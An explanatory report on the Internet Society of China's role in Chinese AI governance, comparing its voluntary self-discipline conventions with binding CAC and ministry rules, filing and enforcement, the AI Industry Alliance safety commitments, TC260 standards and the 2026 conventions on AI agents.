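# The Internet Society of China's role in Chinese AI governance

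## The Internet Society of China and the bodies around it

The Internet Society of China (ISC, 中国互联网协会) is the national association of China's internet industry. English-language press also calls it the China Internet Association, and it is unrelated to the international Internet Society. It comes up in AI governance because it publishes self-discipline conventions (自律公约), sets of commitments that companies sign voluntarily. In July 2026, for example, it issued one on personal information and AI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks for a user by operating other software.

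A convention of this kind is soft law, a written norm that guides conduct but carries no legal penalty of its own. A binding rule is a law, regulation or ministry measure that the state can enforce with orders or penalties. Both can come in numbered articles that set out what companies "shall" do, but they differ in the authority behind them. Everyone who offers domain name services in China has to follow 工业和信息化部's *互联网域名管理办法*, the domain name measures of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which oversees telecoms and industrial policy. The first article cites the Administrative Licensing Law, and the third puts the ministry in charge of supervising the whole field. ISC's copyright convention, in the English text of China Daily's *Self-disciplinary Convention on the Network Copyright on the Internet of China* (2019), applies only to its members, who promise to "seriously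 study and voluntarily observe" copyright laws. Those laws also bind companies that never signed. ISC has written texts of this kind since its early years, beginning with the 2002 text that appears in English as CECC's *Public Pledge of Self-Regulation and Professional Ethics for China's Internet Industry* (2002).

### Founding, members and work

More than 70 sponsors, including network carriers, internet service providers, equipment makers and research institutes, founded the society on 25 May 2001, according to a profile the Internet Society of China (2020) supplied to the UN's Internet Governance Forum. Its government backers included the Ministry of Information Industry, MIIT's forerunner. The society put its membership in 2020 at more than 1,200 companies, institutes, universities and other organisations. ICANNWiki's *Internet Society of China* gives a figure of over 1,300, which includes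 individual experts. The figure of 140 still given in English reference works is long out of date.

Some of the society's work is ordinary for a trade association. It has held the China Internet Conference every year since 2002; the twenty-fifth ran in Beijing from 8 to 10 July 2026, according to 新华网's *2026中国互联网大会在京开幕* (2026). It also publishes an annual report on the development of China's internet and makes policy recommendations to government departments. Other activities are closer to public administration. In a longer, undated profile, the Internet Society of China counts more than 25 committees and teams, including ones for self-discipline, information security, copyright and spam. It runs the 12321 complaints centre for unwanted messages, which takes reports by email, text message, app and hotline. A separate reporting centre for illegal information had received over 3 million reports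 since 2004. The society also promotes credit ratings of internet companies and has signed a memorandum with the Supreme Court on mediating copyright disputes. These are the society's own accounts, but they suggest that a company that ignored every convention could still end up dealing with the society.

A recent initiative about online culture shows how a soft-law text gets from draft to launch. On 16 June 2026, representatives of 44 member organisations met in Beijing to elect officers for the society's committee for network culture and digital media and to comment on a draft of the initiative (新华网, *中国互联网协会网络文化与数字传媒工作委员会换届大会在京召开*, 2026). Two of the new vice-chairs were deputy general managers at subsidiaries of the state carriers China Mobile and China Unicom. The following month, the committee and 40 companies launched the initiative at the society's conference (王 and 张, 2026). That is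 fast for rule-making, and it is possible because nobody has to draft a penalty clause or decide which agency will enforce the text. The committee also plans work on AI ethics and safety, and on copyright in "digital humans", the computer-generated figures that present or perform online.

### How the state supervises an association

In its entry for the ITU exhibition *Converging Digital Intelligence for an Accessible Future*, ISC describes itself as a national non-profit body that the internet industry formed voluntarily. "Voluntarily" is standard legal wording for a member association (社会团体) in China and is compatible with extensive state oversight. Many such associations operate under dual management (双重管理). The registration authority, which for national associations is the Ministry of Civil Affairs, keeps the register and approves the charter. The supervising body (业务主管单位) is the state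 or Party organ that oversees the association.

The accountants' association is a national example of this arrangement. Its members voted for a new charter on 26 June 2018, but it took effect only on 20 August, when the Ministry of Civil Affairs approved it. Under the charter (中国注册会计师协会, 2018), the Ministry of Finance is the supervising body, and both ministries guide and supervise the association's work. The association's registration clauses follow the common pattern, but its powers are a poor guide to ISC's because accountants have their own statute.

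Local governments publish template charters that give more detail on how associations are overseen. An association that adopts Qinghai province's template, 青海省民政厅's *青海省社会团体章程示范文本* (2024), accepts supervision from the departments that regulate its industry as well as from its two formal overseers. It also accepts the Communist Party's overall leadership and sets up an internal Party organisation. Shanghai's template, 上海市民政局's *上海市行业协会商会章程示范文本* (2026), includes a clause for associations with a Party organisation, under which Party members in management take posts in that organisation and its leaders take posts in management. ISC is a national body, so its own charter may differ in detail from these local templates.

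Since 2015 the government has been cutting some of these ties. That year the central Party and government offices issued a plan to separate industry associations from government agencies (脱钩, often translated as "decoupling"). The plan covered organisation, functions, assets and finances, personnel, and matters such as Party-building and foreign affairs. In 2019 the government extended the reform from pilots to associations in general. A decoupled association no longer has a supervising body, and the notes to Beijing's template, *北京市社会团体章程示范文本*, allow it to delete the passages about one, but not the article on Party leadership.

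Whether ISC has gone through the reform is unclear. Its profiles for international audiences mention neither a supervising body nor a decoupling. If it still has a supervising body, MIIT is the obvious candidate. If it doesn't, MIIT still regulates the carriers and service providers among its members, and the registration authority and the Party organisation remain in place. The society is therefore supervised either way, but it is unclear whether a ministry also has a formal say in its internal affairs, such as the number of its officers, on which Beijing's template calls for consultation with the supervising body. The profiles also omit the society's budget and sources of income. This is arguably the more serious gap, because an association funded by members' fees faces different pressures from one funded by ministry commissions.

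### Who leads it

The careers of the society's leaders are easier to trace than its legal ties. Yang Jie, the current chair, previously headed China Telecom and then China Mobile, both state-controlled. He left China Mobile in October 2025 when he reached the mandatory retirement age, according to Caixin's *China Mobile Names China Unicom Chief as New Chairman* (2025). Seven months later he became chair of ISC's sixth council, as the trade reporter 吴 (2026) wrote in *独家：中国移动原董事长杨杰卸任后一直活跃在一线 这次又有新动态*. Shang Bing, who was ISC's president in 2020, had been a vice-minister at MIIT and then chairman of China Mobile. Yang had earlier succeeded him there, as Capacity Media reported in *China Telecom chairman Yang Jie moves across to lead China Mobile*.

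The ISC also has ties to the ministry's technical leadership. Zhao Zhiguo, an ISC vice-chair in July 2026 according to 王 and 张, is a former chief engineer of MIIT. 宫 (2026) reported for Xinhua, in *2026（第二十五届）中国互联网大会启幕 算力与Token成为最热关键词*, that the ministry's current chief engineer, Zhong Zhihong, and Yang both spoke at the opening of that month's conference. Wu Hequan, a former ISC chair and a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, gave the keynote.

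Yang, Shang and Zhao had all held senior posts in the ministry or in companies it regulates, and they brought their contacts with them. These ties don't establish a chain of command. A retired chief engineer knows what his old ministry wants, but his presence on the council doesn't show who decides what goes into a convention.

### Regulators, institutes and other associations

Most of the bodies around ISC belong to one of two lines of control, and MIIT heads the first. The ministry answers to the State Council, China's cabinet, and can issue binding measures like the domain name rules. It oversees the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute that publishes studies and runs tests but cannot make binding rules.

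CAICT in turn houses the secretariat of the AI Industry Alliance (AIIA, 中国人工智能产业发展联盟), a national alliance of companies and institutes that can issue voluntary commitments and technical specifications. The alliance does much of its work in working groups, and in June 2026 it began preparing one on services priced by the token, the small unit of text AI companies use to measure usage. CAICT took the lead, and the 22 organisations involved included Huawei Cloud, Baidu's cloud business and the three big carriers, according to 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心's *网信产业动态周报* (2026). A Shenzhen association uses the same initials on its standards, so a document marked "AIIA" may come from either body.

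The second line belongs to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content, data and public AI services. CAC is also a Party office, the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, as USITO's *China Federation of Internet Societies Established* notes. It issues binding measures and runs the filing system (备案), with which many public generative AI services must register.

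CAC has its own association, the China Federation of Internet Societies (CFIS, 中国网络社会组织联合会), which is easy to confuse with ISC. It launched on 9 May 2018 under CAC's supervision, with a former deputy head of CAC in charge. Its vice-chairs included Jack Ma of Alibaba, Pony Ma of Tencent, Robin Li of Baidu and a vice-minister of propaganda, according to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018). CFIS is a federation of associations, whereas ISC's members are mainly companies and institutions, but CFIS can issue the same kind of voluntary text as ISC.

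The National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) doesn't fit neatly into either line. It drafts national cybersecurity standards, including those for AI, under the Standardization Administration of China, while CAC coordinates cybersecurity policy. Most of these standards are recommendations, but a regulator can give them practical force by checking whether companies follow them.

| Body | Answers to | What it can issue | Legal force |
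|---|---|---|---|
| ISC | Ministry of Civil Affairs as registrar; close ties to MIIT | Self-discipline conventions, initiatives, reports | Voluntary |
| MIIT | State Council | Ministry measures | Binding |
| CAICT | MIIT | Research reports, test results | None |
| AI Industry Alliance | Secretariat at CAICT | Commitments, technical specifications | Voluntary |
| CAC | Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission | Measures, filing requirements | Binding |
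| CFIS | CAC | Conventions, initiatives | Voluntary |
| TC260 | Standardization Administration | Draft national standards, technical guidance | Mostly recommended |

### AI safety dialogue

ISC also takes part in discussions of AI safety that produce no rules. In 2024 it helped to initiate the West Bund Dialogue (西岸对话), a Shanghai-based network on AI safety and governance. The other initiators included Shanghai Jiao Tong University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the government of Xuhui district, and the research arms of Alibaba and Tencent joined as co-founders. They adopted four principles: public, scientific, responsible and agile. The "responsible" principle calls for arrangements whose binding force depends on the level of risk, which would leave room for both conventions and regulation. The programme consists of regular meetings between officials, companies and researchers, shared case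 studies and policy tools, AI literacy work, and dialogue with other countries. The founding document sets no safety threshold and no test that participants have to pass, so ISC's role as an initiator is better evidence of its standing than of any commitment.

The society is more deeply involved in the China Internet Governance Forum (China IGF), the national counterpart of the UN forum, and lists it among its own committees and teams. When China IGF made its submission to the UN's Global Digital Compact, its chair was Huang Chengqing, an ISC vice-president, and its secretary-general was ISC's director of international affairs. The executive vice-chair came from the China Internet Network Information Center, which runs the country's .cn domain, and a deputy secretary-general came from CAICT. Huang still held both posts in 2025, when he was listed as a speaker for a session at the global forum,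 IGF's *China's Practices in Responsible AI Governance* (2025).

The submission makes three proposals on AI: a UN platform for AI governance similar to the Internet Governance Forum, national frameworks for assessing the ethical impact of AI, and education in AI ethics and digital skills. The Chinese text, which prevails where the two versions differ, is more specific about assessment than the English one, listing transparency agreements, impact tests, external audits and oversight throughout a system's life cycle. The eight people who wrote the AI chapter came from universities and a research institute on international relations, and none gave ISC as an affiliation. Huang and his ISC colleague, however, coordinated the submission as a whole.

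## How the society's voluntary pledges relate to binding rules

ISC's 2002 pledge shows in some detail what a company takes on when it signs one of the society's texts. It has 31 articles, seven of them on implementation. Articles 5 and 19 put ISC in charge of the pledge. The society organises it and checks whether signatories keep it, according to the bilingual text archived in 2004 by CECC, a US congressional commission on China. It also tells signatories about new laws and policies, and tells the government what signatories want.

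Under Article 22, any signatory can report another to ISC and ask for an investigation. ISC can also open an investigation itself. It reports the findings to all signatories. Users and companies outside the pledge have no right to request an investigation, although Article 18 commits the industry to accept public criticism. The pledge sets no deadline for an investigation, no standard of evidence and no hearing for the accused company. Under Article 21, signatories in a dispute are to negotiate first, with ISC mediating if they want.

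Article 23 provides two sanctions: a notice circulated among the signatories, or loss of signatory status. Both require a verified breach that has done some harm. The English version refers to revoking "membership", which sounds like expulsion from ISC, but the Chinese text means only membership of the pledge (公约成员资格). Article 28 lets a signatory leave at any time by notifying the society, so the heaviest sanction only removes a company from a pledge it could already leave. The only other penalty is embarrassment, which is limited because the notice stays among signatories. An outsider might notice a missing name in the lists of joiners and leavers that ISC must publish periodically.

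The pledge provides no appeal for a company that loses its status. Article 24 lets signatories report misconduct by ISC or its staff to the society's department in charge (主管部门). The department might well step in after such a report, but the pledge doesn't give it the power to reverse a sanction. The article also implies that ISC had a government department above it in 2002, though its formal position may have changed since.

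### What signatories promise

Much of the pledge commits companies to obeying the state's rules. In Article 6, they promise to follow internet laws, regulations and policies. In Article 9, providers of online information promise to comply with the state's rules for such services, keep out material that endangers state security or social stability, monitor what users post "according to law", and remove harmful information promptly. Companies already had these duties, but signing the pledge also subjected them to checks by the ISC and gave competitors a right to complain.

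Some clauses seem to do more than repeat existing law. In Article 10, access providers agree to inspect domestic and foreign websites and refuse access to those that spread harmful information, and the article cites no law for this. In Article 8, signatories promise to keep users' information confidential and to use it only for purposes they have told users about. China's general law on personal information took effect in November 2021, nearly two decades after the pledge. A voluntary text can therefore cover a subject before a comprehensive law does, so each new one is worth checking for clauses like this.

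### Where the law mentions self-discipline

The pledge's authority comes from the consent of the founding companies, whose signing brings it into effect under Article 26. The text cites no statute as its basis, though Article 1 refers to a policy slogan about developing the internet vigorously while strengthening its administration.

Later rules mention industry self-discipline, usually in a single sentence. A typical example is Article 5 of the 2024 provisions on unfair competition online (*网络反不正当竞争暂行规定*), under which industry organisations "should strengthen industry self-discipline" (应当加强行业自律) and guide their members to compete lawfully. The same article lets anyone report a suspected breach to the market regulator, which must handle the report promptly, so a complainant can bypass the association. The Cybersecurity Law and the 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms contain similar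 clauses on self-discipline, under which industry bodies draw up codes or standards and guide companies in following the law.

These clauses give associations a job but no powers. They don't entitle an association to fine a company, demand its records or bind a firm that hasn't signed a pledge. An association's leverage comes from its charter, its members' agreement and its contacts in government.

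Competition law also limits what a pledge may contain. The State Council's antitrust commission issued guidelines for associations, *关于行业协会的反垄断指南* (2024), which define them as bodies that provide services and "self-discipline management" for an industry. The guidelines say an association should promote lawful competition but must not organise its members into a monopoly agreement, written or oral. A convention in which competitors promised each other a minimum price could easily break that rule. Associations may still do some work on prices, such as surveying average costs in industries with severe price wars, under the guidance of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and the ministry for that industry, as 魏 (2025) reported for Xinhua.

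### Filing, inspection and penalties

The main binding text on public AI services is *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), the Interim Measures for generative AI services. CAC issued it with six other bodies, including MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security, and it took effect on 15 August 2023. It covers services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. It does not apply to companies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public.

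The Interim Measures have no clause on self-discipline. The closest provision is Article 5, which says the state supports cooperation among industry organisations, companies, universities and others on innovation, data, applications and risk prevention. Associations have no role in approving or inspecting services.

The duties apply to providers. Under Article 17, a service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability" must undergo a security assessment and complete the algorithm filing procedure. That phrase covers services that could shape public debate or move people to act together. Article 19 lets regulators inspect a service and requires the provider to explain the source and size of its training data, how workers labelled it and how the algorithm works. Under Article 14, a provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the problem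 (for example, by further training the model) and report to the authorities.

Guangzhou's official filing guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, separates algorithm filing from large-model filing. A provider must file its algorithm within ten working days of starting the service and include a self-assessment of the algorithm. A model filing goes to the provincial cyberspace office, which forwards it to CAC, and CAC publishes the filing numbers of those that succeed. A company that builds its service on another company's filed model goes through a lighter process called registration (登记). In January and February 2026, 48 services completed filing and 46 applications completed registration, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026).

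Under Article 21, regulators first apply the penalties in existing laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. If those laws have no applicable penalty, regulators can issue a warning or public criticism and order the company to fix the problem by a deadline. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, they can order it to suspend the service. Criminal liability is also possible.

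Suppose a company with a public chatbot has signed a pledge modelled on the 2002 text and breaks a promise that goes beyond the law. If another signatory complains and ISC investigates, the company can at most lose its status as a signatory, and the chatbot stays online. If the broken promise instead restates a legal duty, such as one on personal information, a regulator can also punish the company under the relevant law.

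Suppose a company has kept every pledge but never filed a chatbot that requires filing. Any user can complain to the authorities under Article 18. Regulators can inspect the service, and the company must cooperate. If no harsher law applies, it may receive only a warning and an order to comply by a deadline. But it cannot withdraw from the filing obligation, and if it ignores the order, regulators can take the chatbot offline.

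### The scale of enforcement in 2026

The CAC launched a campaign against misuse of AI in April 2026 and announced the results of its first phase on 6 July. Regulators had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). They had also removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information, acted against more than 26,000 accounts, and taken down over 1,300 AI goods on sale and nine open-source datasets.

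MLex's *China removes 14,000 illegal AI products in nationwide cleanup* (2026) reports that the authorities removed all 14,000 products, but the Chinese verb, 处置, is broader and can cover an order to correct a fault. The total also doesn't show how many providers had failed to file, because the campaign targeted weak content filters, the poisoning of AI training data and missing labels on AI-generated content as well as unfiled and unregistered models. The number is far higher than in the first phase of an earlier campaign, when CAC processed just over 3,500 AI products, according to MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative*. The campaigns may have differed in scope, so the fourfold increase doesn't show that violations rose at the same rate.

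CAC also runs narrower enforcement actions. In one against unlabelled AI content, it penalised 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content* (2026).

Private companies do part of this enforcement. Merits & Tree noted that during the April campaign Huawei added an app store check on whether generative AI services had completed filing and labelling. An unfiled chatbot could therefore lose access to users through the store before any official opened a case. App stores have a reason to run such checks because the state can hold them to account, but they face no similar pressure over broken pledges.

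### A test case on pricing and algorithms

ISC's voluntary initiative on platform pricing covers the same subject as a binding text, the Rules for Price Behavior on Internet Platforms, which NDRC, SAMR and CAC issued jointly. They consulted the public on a draft from 23 August to 22 September 2025, according to 环球网's *三部门联合出台新规*, and issued the final version, with 29 articles, on 9 December. It took effect on 10 April 2026, the same day that GMT8 Press' *The China Internet Association has issued the Internet Platform Price Behavior Self-discipline* (2026) summarized ISC's seven points.

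The table lists the society's voluntary pledges beside the corresponding articles of the state's rules. PPC Land's *China mandates new rules targeting platform pricing and behavioral tracking compliance* describes those articles one by one.

| ISC initiative | State pricing rules |
|---|---|
| Obey the law and respect the rights of the parties to a sale | General duty throughout |
| Let merchants set prices; no demand for the "lowest price on the internet" or automatic price matching | Article 5 bars the same demands |
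| Mark prices clearly and explain promotions truthfully | Articles 7, 10 and 18 |
| Don't disrupt the market by selling below cost | Article 14, with exceptions |
| Don't use data and algorithms for unreasonable price differences | Article 15 |
| Prevent price collusion and strengthen internal controls | Articles 16 and 24 |
| Make automatic renewals easy to cancel; no improper bundling | Articles 17 and 20 |

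Every point in ISC's pledge has a counterpart in the state's rules, which are usually more exact. Article 14, for example, bars sales below cost that aim to drive out competitors or monopolise the market. It makes exceptions for fresh, seasonal and surplus goods, and allows for services that have long been free to users. GMT8 Press's summary of ISC's point on dumping includes no such exceptions. Read literally, the point could be stricter than the law, but the exceptions are more likely missing because the text is shorter than because ISC decided to forbid such sales.

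The algorithm clause comes closest to adding a duty. Article 15 bars platforms from charging consumers different prices for the same goods under the same conditions, based on their habits or ability to pay, without their knowledge. ISC's clause bars "unreasonable" differences and doesn't mention knowledge, so it might also cover differences that a platform has disclosed. Even then, the duty wouldn't be new, because the 2022 algorithm provisions already prohibited unreasonable price differences based on consumers' preferences or trading habits, as 解, 任 and 周 (2026) explain in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*. MIIT and CAC were among the bodies that issued those provisions. A separate set of rules on platforms' own rulebooks, *网络交易平台规则监督管理办法* (2025), has applied since 1 February 2026 and also bars this kind of pricing, according to Xin in *China tightens oversight of online platform rules, curbs price discrimination*.

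The binding rules also include much that ISC left out. A platform that changes its fees must seek merchants' views on its homepage for at least seven days. Platforms must also have internal price supervisors, keep transaction records, and cooperate with algorithm filing and security assessments where those apply. Regulators can call in a platform's managers, demand information and investigate. They impose no penalty for minor, harmless breaches that the company corrects promptly, as Allen & Gledhill's *China’s new internet platform pricing rules* (2026) points out.

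The initiative also did little to prepare companies, because their preparation was well advanced by the time ISC published it. Regulators had set aside the four months before the start date for this preparation. An NDRC official explained in GMT8 Press' *Why is the implementation date of the "Internet Platform Price Behavior Rules"* (2025) that regulators planned to have major platforms check themselves against the requirements one by one. The day before the rules took effect, the three agencies announced that they had held a guidance meeting with platforms and found problems at some of them, according to CCPIT's *China prepares for new online platform price rules* (2026).

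The initiative is best read as a restatement, timed to support the new rules. Under Article 25 of those rules, associations should guide platforms and merchants towards compliance. The NDRC had described their role in similar terms when the draft came out, in GMT8 Press' *Officials in charge of the National Development and Reform Commission answered questions* (2025). A short list from the industry's own association may reach managers who would never read the rules' 29 articles. The agencies remained responsible for finding and punishing breaches.

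Platforms might have behaved worse without ISC's initiative, but the government clearly didn't think it was enough. On 15 September 2026 SAMR and the culture and tourism ministry called in six hotel-booking platforms, including Meituan, JD and Ctrip, for a guidance meeting. All six then publicly promised not to demand exclusive deals or the lowest price online, according to 中金在线's *六大平台集体承诺！中秋国庆订酒店是否更优惠？* (2026). Regulators had fined Ctrip in July for abusing its market position, which probably influenced the platforms more than ISC's list had. In October seven government departments again targeted "automatic price matching" and "lowest price" demands, as 新京报 reported in *7部门：纠治电商平台“自动跟价”“全网最低价”等无序竞争行为* (2026). Six days later the State Council approved in principle a draft amendment to the Price Law that specifies what counts as unfair pricing and who is liable for it, according to 钛媒体's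 *国常会* (2026).

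## How AI work is divided among the society, CAICT's alliance and TC260

ISC is one of several bodies that write soft law on AI. The AI Industry Alliance (AIIA), which CAICT runs, collects companies' promises on AI safety. The standards committee TC260 writes technical requirements that an inspector can test a product against. Both are formally voluntary, but a technical requirement is much more useful than a promise to a regulator deciding on an application.

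### The alliance's commitments

On 31 May 2019, the alliance published a draft "joint pledge" on AI self-discipline and took comments until 30 June. At the time, the alliance had more than 250 regular members, and its 29 vice-chairs included Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. DigiChina, which translated the draft, called the alliance "pseudo-official" because institutions led by CAICT had launched it.

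Most of the draft's 18 articles set out principles. Under Article 5, people should be able to supervise an AI system and promptly take control of it. Under Article 7, companies should collect personal information only where this is lawful, legitimate and necessary. The articles on oversight are thin. Article 10 calls for building industry supervision gradually, and Article 16 encourages companies and others to accept supervision by society. The draft has no complaints procedure or penalties, so it is weaker on paper than ISC's 2002 pledge, under which signatories can report each other. Article 17 supports other organisations in writing their own norms for particular industries, which is roughly what several associations did for AI agents seven years later.

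The alliance's next major text was more practical. Seventeen companies were the first to sign the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) that December. They included large platforms such as Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, the state carrier China Mobile, and younger model developers such as Zhipu and DeepSeek (which the English translation calls "DeepQuest"). The companies made six commitments:

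1. Appoint a safety lead and a specialised team, and manage risks throughout development and deployment.
2. Test models before release or update, including by red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour.
3. Protect training data from tampering, and users' data from unauthorised access.
4. Monitor the hardware and software that AI systems run on, and prepare for security incidents.
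5. Publish a model's functions, limits and risks.
6. Research the risks of frontier uses, including agents and robots.

An outsider could check whether a company has kept some of these commitments, such as naming a safety lead, but others depend on the company's own judgement. The first commitment, for instance, lets each company choose its own "realistic" risk baseline, so two signatories could set very different limits and both comply.

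The expanded version came out in Shanghai on 26 July 2025 under the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of research institutions. Yu Xiaohui, head of CAICT and secretary-general of the alliance, led the launch with representatives of Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and others, according to CAICT's announcement of the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). The first five commitments are almost unchanged. A new seventh commitment covers international cooperation, public education and skills training.

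The sixth commitment changed more than the announcement suggests. In 2024, signatories promised to assess bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in frontier applications such as agents. The 2025 version deals with misuse of AI in frontier fields and high-risk settings, and no longer mentions agents. It is broader in one way, since people can misuse any system, but it drops the explicit promise to assess systems that might behave in ways their developers can't control.

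CAICT said it would work with the signatories to put the framework into practice through disclosure, testing and verification. Its announcement includes no timetable, pass mark or consequence for a company that fails a test. CAICT has the technical staff to check the companies, but they belong to an alliance it runs, so it also has an interest in keeping them as members.

### How a voluntary standard becomes a practical requirement

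A recommended TC260 standard matters most when a company has to complete a government procedure and officials use the standard to judge its application.

The clearest example is TC260's *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which the committee published as a technical document in February 2024 and which later became a recommended national standard. The Interim Measures require a security assessment from public-facing services that could shape opinion, and TC260's document sets the passing scores that the Measures leave out. In one test, the provider asks the model at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and reviewers must find at least 90% of the answers acceptable. Providers are to assess themselves against the document and submit the results when they file.

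A company could in theory use a different method, but it couldn't complete the filing it needs until it persuaded the cyberspace office that its method was as good. Most companies will find it easier to follow the standard. The alliance's commitment on red-teaming covers similar topics, but it sets no score, and no filing depends on it.

### The May 2026 policy on agents

Between May and November 2026, government bodies, TC260 and three associations all issued texts on AI agents.

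| Date in 2026 | Text | Issuer or organiser | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May | Implementation Opinions | CAC, NDRC and MIIT | Development and governance of agents |
| 1 July | Deployment guide | TC260 | Secure installation and use of agents |
| July (reported on 13 July) | Self-discipline convention | ISC | Personal information and agents |
| August (reported on 25 August) | Self-discipline convention | Payment & Clearing Association of China | Use of agents in payments |
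| 4 November | Self-discipline convention | CFIS, with CAICT and companies | Trust, connections and security among agents |

The Implementation Opinions (实施意见) provide the framework for the later texts. They define agents as systems that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and act autonomously. They also divide decisions into those only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those an agent may make alone, though the user keeps the final say in all three cases.

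Point 11 sorts agents by where people use them and how much harm they could do, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. In sensitive sectors and key industries, CAC and the relevant regulators decide which uses are allowed and apply measures such as filing, testing and product recalls. For everyday entertainment and office work, the government relies more on companies' self-assessments, reporting, platform rules and industry self-discipline, so an association's convention matters most for these lower-risk agents.

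Two further points give associations specific work. Point 13 encourages associations and major companies to write rules together on functional compliance, algorithm governance, intellectual property and fair competition. Point 14 calls for voluntary credit evaluation of companies in the agent business, with "lawful disciplinary actions" for conduct such as false advertising or hiding defects. A poor public rating could hurt a company more than being removed from a list of signatories. ISC already promotes credit ratings of internet companies, so it is a plausible candidate to run such a scheme.

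The Opinions are a policy document, not a binding rule like the Interim Measures. Xinhua called them guidelines in its English headline, *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official described them as "a concrete measure for carrying out" the State Council's "AI+" policy, which aims to raise the adoption of agents and other new AI products above 70% by 2027. The Opinions are therefore meant to spread agents as well as control them. According to the World Internet Conference (2026), an international organisation that holds an annual summit in Wuzhen, the three departments promised supporting policies and better coordination to complete the main tasks. The points on governance and self-discipline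 mostly set out what officials and industry should develop, and any filing or recall duty has to come from other laws and standards.

Some secondary accounts give 15 July 2026 as the date the Opinions became enforceable. Xinhua's report on the day of issue mentions no such date, and a document of this kind doesn't need one the way a ministry measure does. The date may belong to another text, since a summary of several measures could easily have attached one measure's date to another. Zhao's *China's new AI rules*, for example, discusses agents alongside new rules on AI ethics and on AI that imitates people, all as developments of July 2026.

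### TC260's guide to deploying agents

TC260 was the first to act after the Opinions. Its 1 July guide is for organisations that deploy or use agents based on large models, according to Digital Policy Alert. The committee's secretariat issued it as a "practice guide", which is advisory and ranks below a national standard.

Hong Kong's privacy commissioner drew on the guide for a safety checklist in 私隱專員公署's *人工智能(AI)：個人資料保障模範框架* (2026), which gives a good idea of the guide's level of detail. The checklist runs from choosing an agent to removing it, and its items are specific enough that an IT department could quickly check whether it meets each one. Before installation, users should get the files from an official source and verify them. They should give the agent the fewest permissions it needs, never run it with administrator rights, switch on its logs, and define in advance which operations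 count as high-risk. While using it, they should regularly review its long-term memory by hand and withdraw sensitive permissions promptly.

The Hong Kong document also shows how a technical text can spread without legal force. Its definition of agentic AI comes from TC260's guide and has the same five elements as the one in the Opinions. The commissioner borrowed the definition without adopting mainland law. Hong Kong organisations must still comply with the city's own privacy ordinance, and the checklist is only advice on how to do so.

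On 29 July TC260 opened a two-week consultation on another practice guide, which covers security when agents interact, according to Digital Policy Alert. Both guides are only advice for now, but either could gain practical force, as the generative AI requirements did, if regulators later use it to judge filings or inspections.

### ISC's July convention

ISC released its convention, the 智能体个人信息保护自律公约, at a forum on users' rights and personal information during the China Internet Conference. The convention is meant to standardise how AI agents collect, process and use personal data. Its 31 initial signatories included Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and Volcengine (ByteDance's cloud business), according to TechNode.

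The signatories are to set up risk controls at every stage of data handling, including collection, storage and processing, according to 雷峰网's *《智能体个人信息保护自律公约》发布 31家企业共促AI生态规范* (2026). That is the most specific commitment in the launch coverage, which didn't reproduce the convention's articles. An agent that books a trip may read the user's email, pass a passport number to an airline and remember both for next time. A useful convention would say when the agent has to ask the user again, how long it may keep the number, and who is responsible if another company's agent leaks it, but the launch coverage doesn't answer these questions.

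They also contain nothing on monitoring, complaints or penalties. ISC may have kept the system from its 2002 pledge, which included investigations and loss of signatory status, or it may have left compliance to each company. Officials from MIIT and the State Administration for Market Regulation attended the forum, which shows only that the government approved of the event.

The publicity also gives little help in judging compliance. Both 雷峰网 and 凤凰网科技's *《智能体个人信息保护自律公约》发布 连尚集团等31家企业为首批签署方* (2026) quote only one company, LinkSure (连尚集团), whose chief executive promised a system for protecting personal information over an agent's whole life cycle but gave no date. The Opinions and TC260's guide were already out, so both articles are only partly right to present the convention as filling a gap in rules specific to agents. But ISC did get named companies to make a public promise on this subject,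 which neither of those texts included.

### The payment convention

In August the Payment & Clearing Association of China, which represents banks and payment companies, issued a convention on the use of agents in payments (智能体支付应用自律公约), as 中国网 (2026) reported in *中国支付清算协会发布《智能体支付应用自律公约》*. Payments are a natural subject for a specialised body. Misreading an instruction is more serious when an agent is paying a bill than when it is drafting an email, because the user can lose money and someone has to decide whether the user authorised the transfer.

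Like ISC's conventions, this one binds only companies that accept it. But finance is a likely candidate for the stricter tier under the Opinions, where regulators can use filing, testing and recalls, so the association's regulator is likely to want more than self-discipline.

### The November convention

The broadest of the three conventions, the 智能体发展自律公约, came out on 4 November at the World Internet Conference's summit in Wuzhen. CFIS, the federation under CAC, organised the convention, and CAICT drafted it with companies including Tencent, Ant, Alibaba, Huawei, Xiaomi and Baidu. It had 20 founders in all, according to 快科技's *国内头部20家单位联手！《智能体发展自律公约》正式发布* (2026). 财经网's *中国信通院、腾讯、蚂蚁、阿里、抖音等共同起草发布智能体发展自律公约* (2026) mentions other organisers but doesn't name them.

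The founders presented the convention as a way to carry out the Opinions' task of strengthening industry self-discipline. Its eight measures cover:

- trust between agents
- infrastructure for connecting them
- interoperability
- security
- governance
- users' rights
- wider use in industry
- sharing the technology

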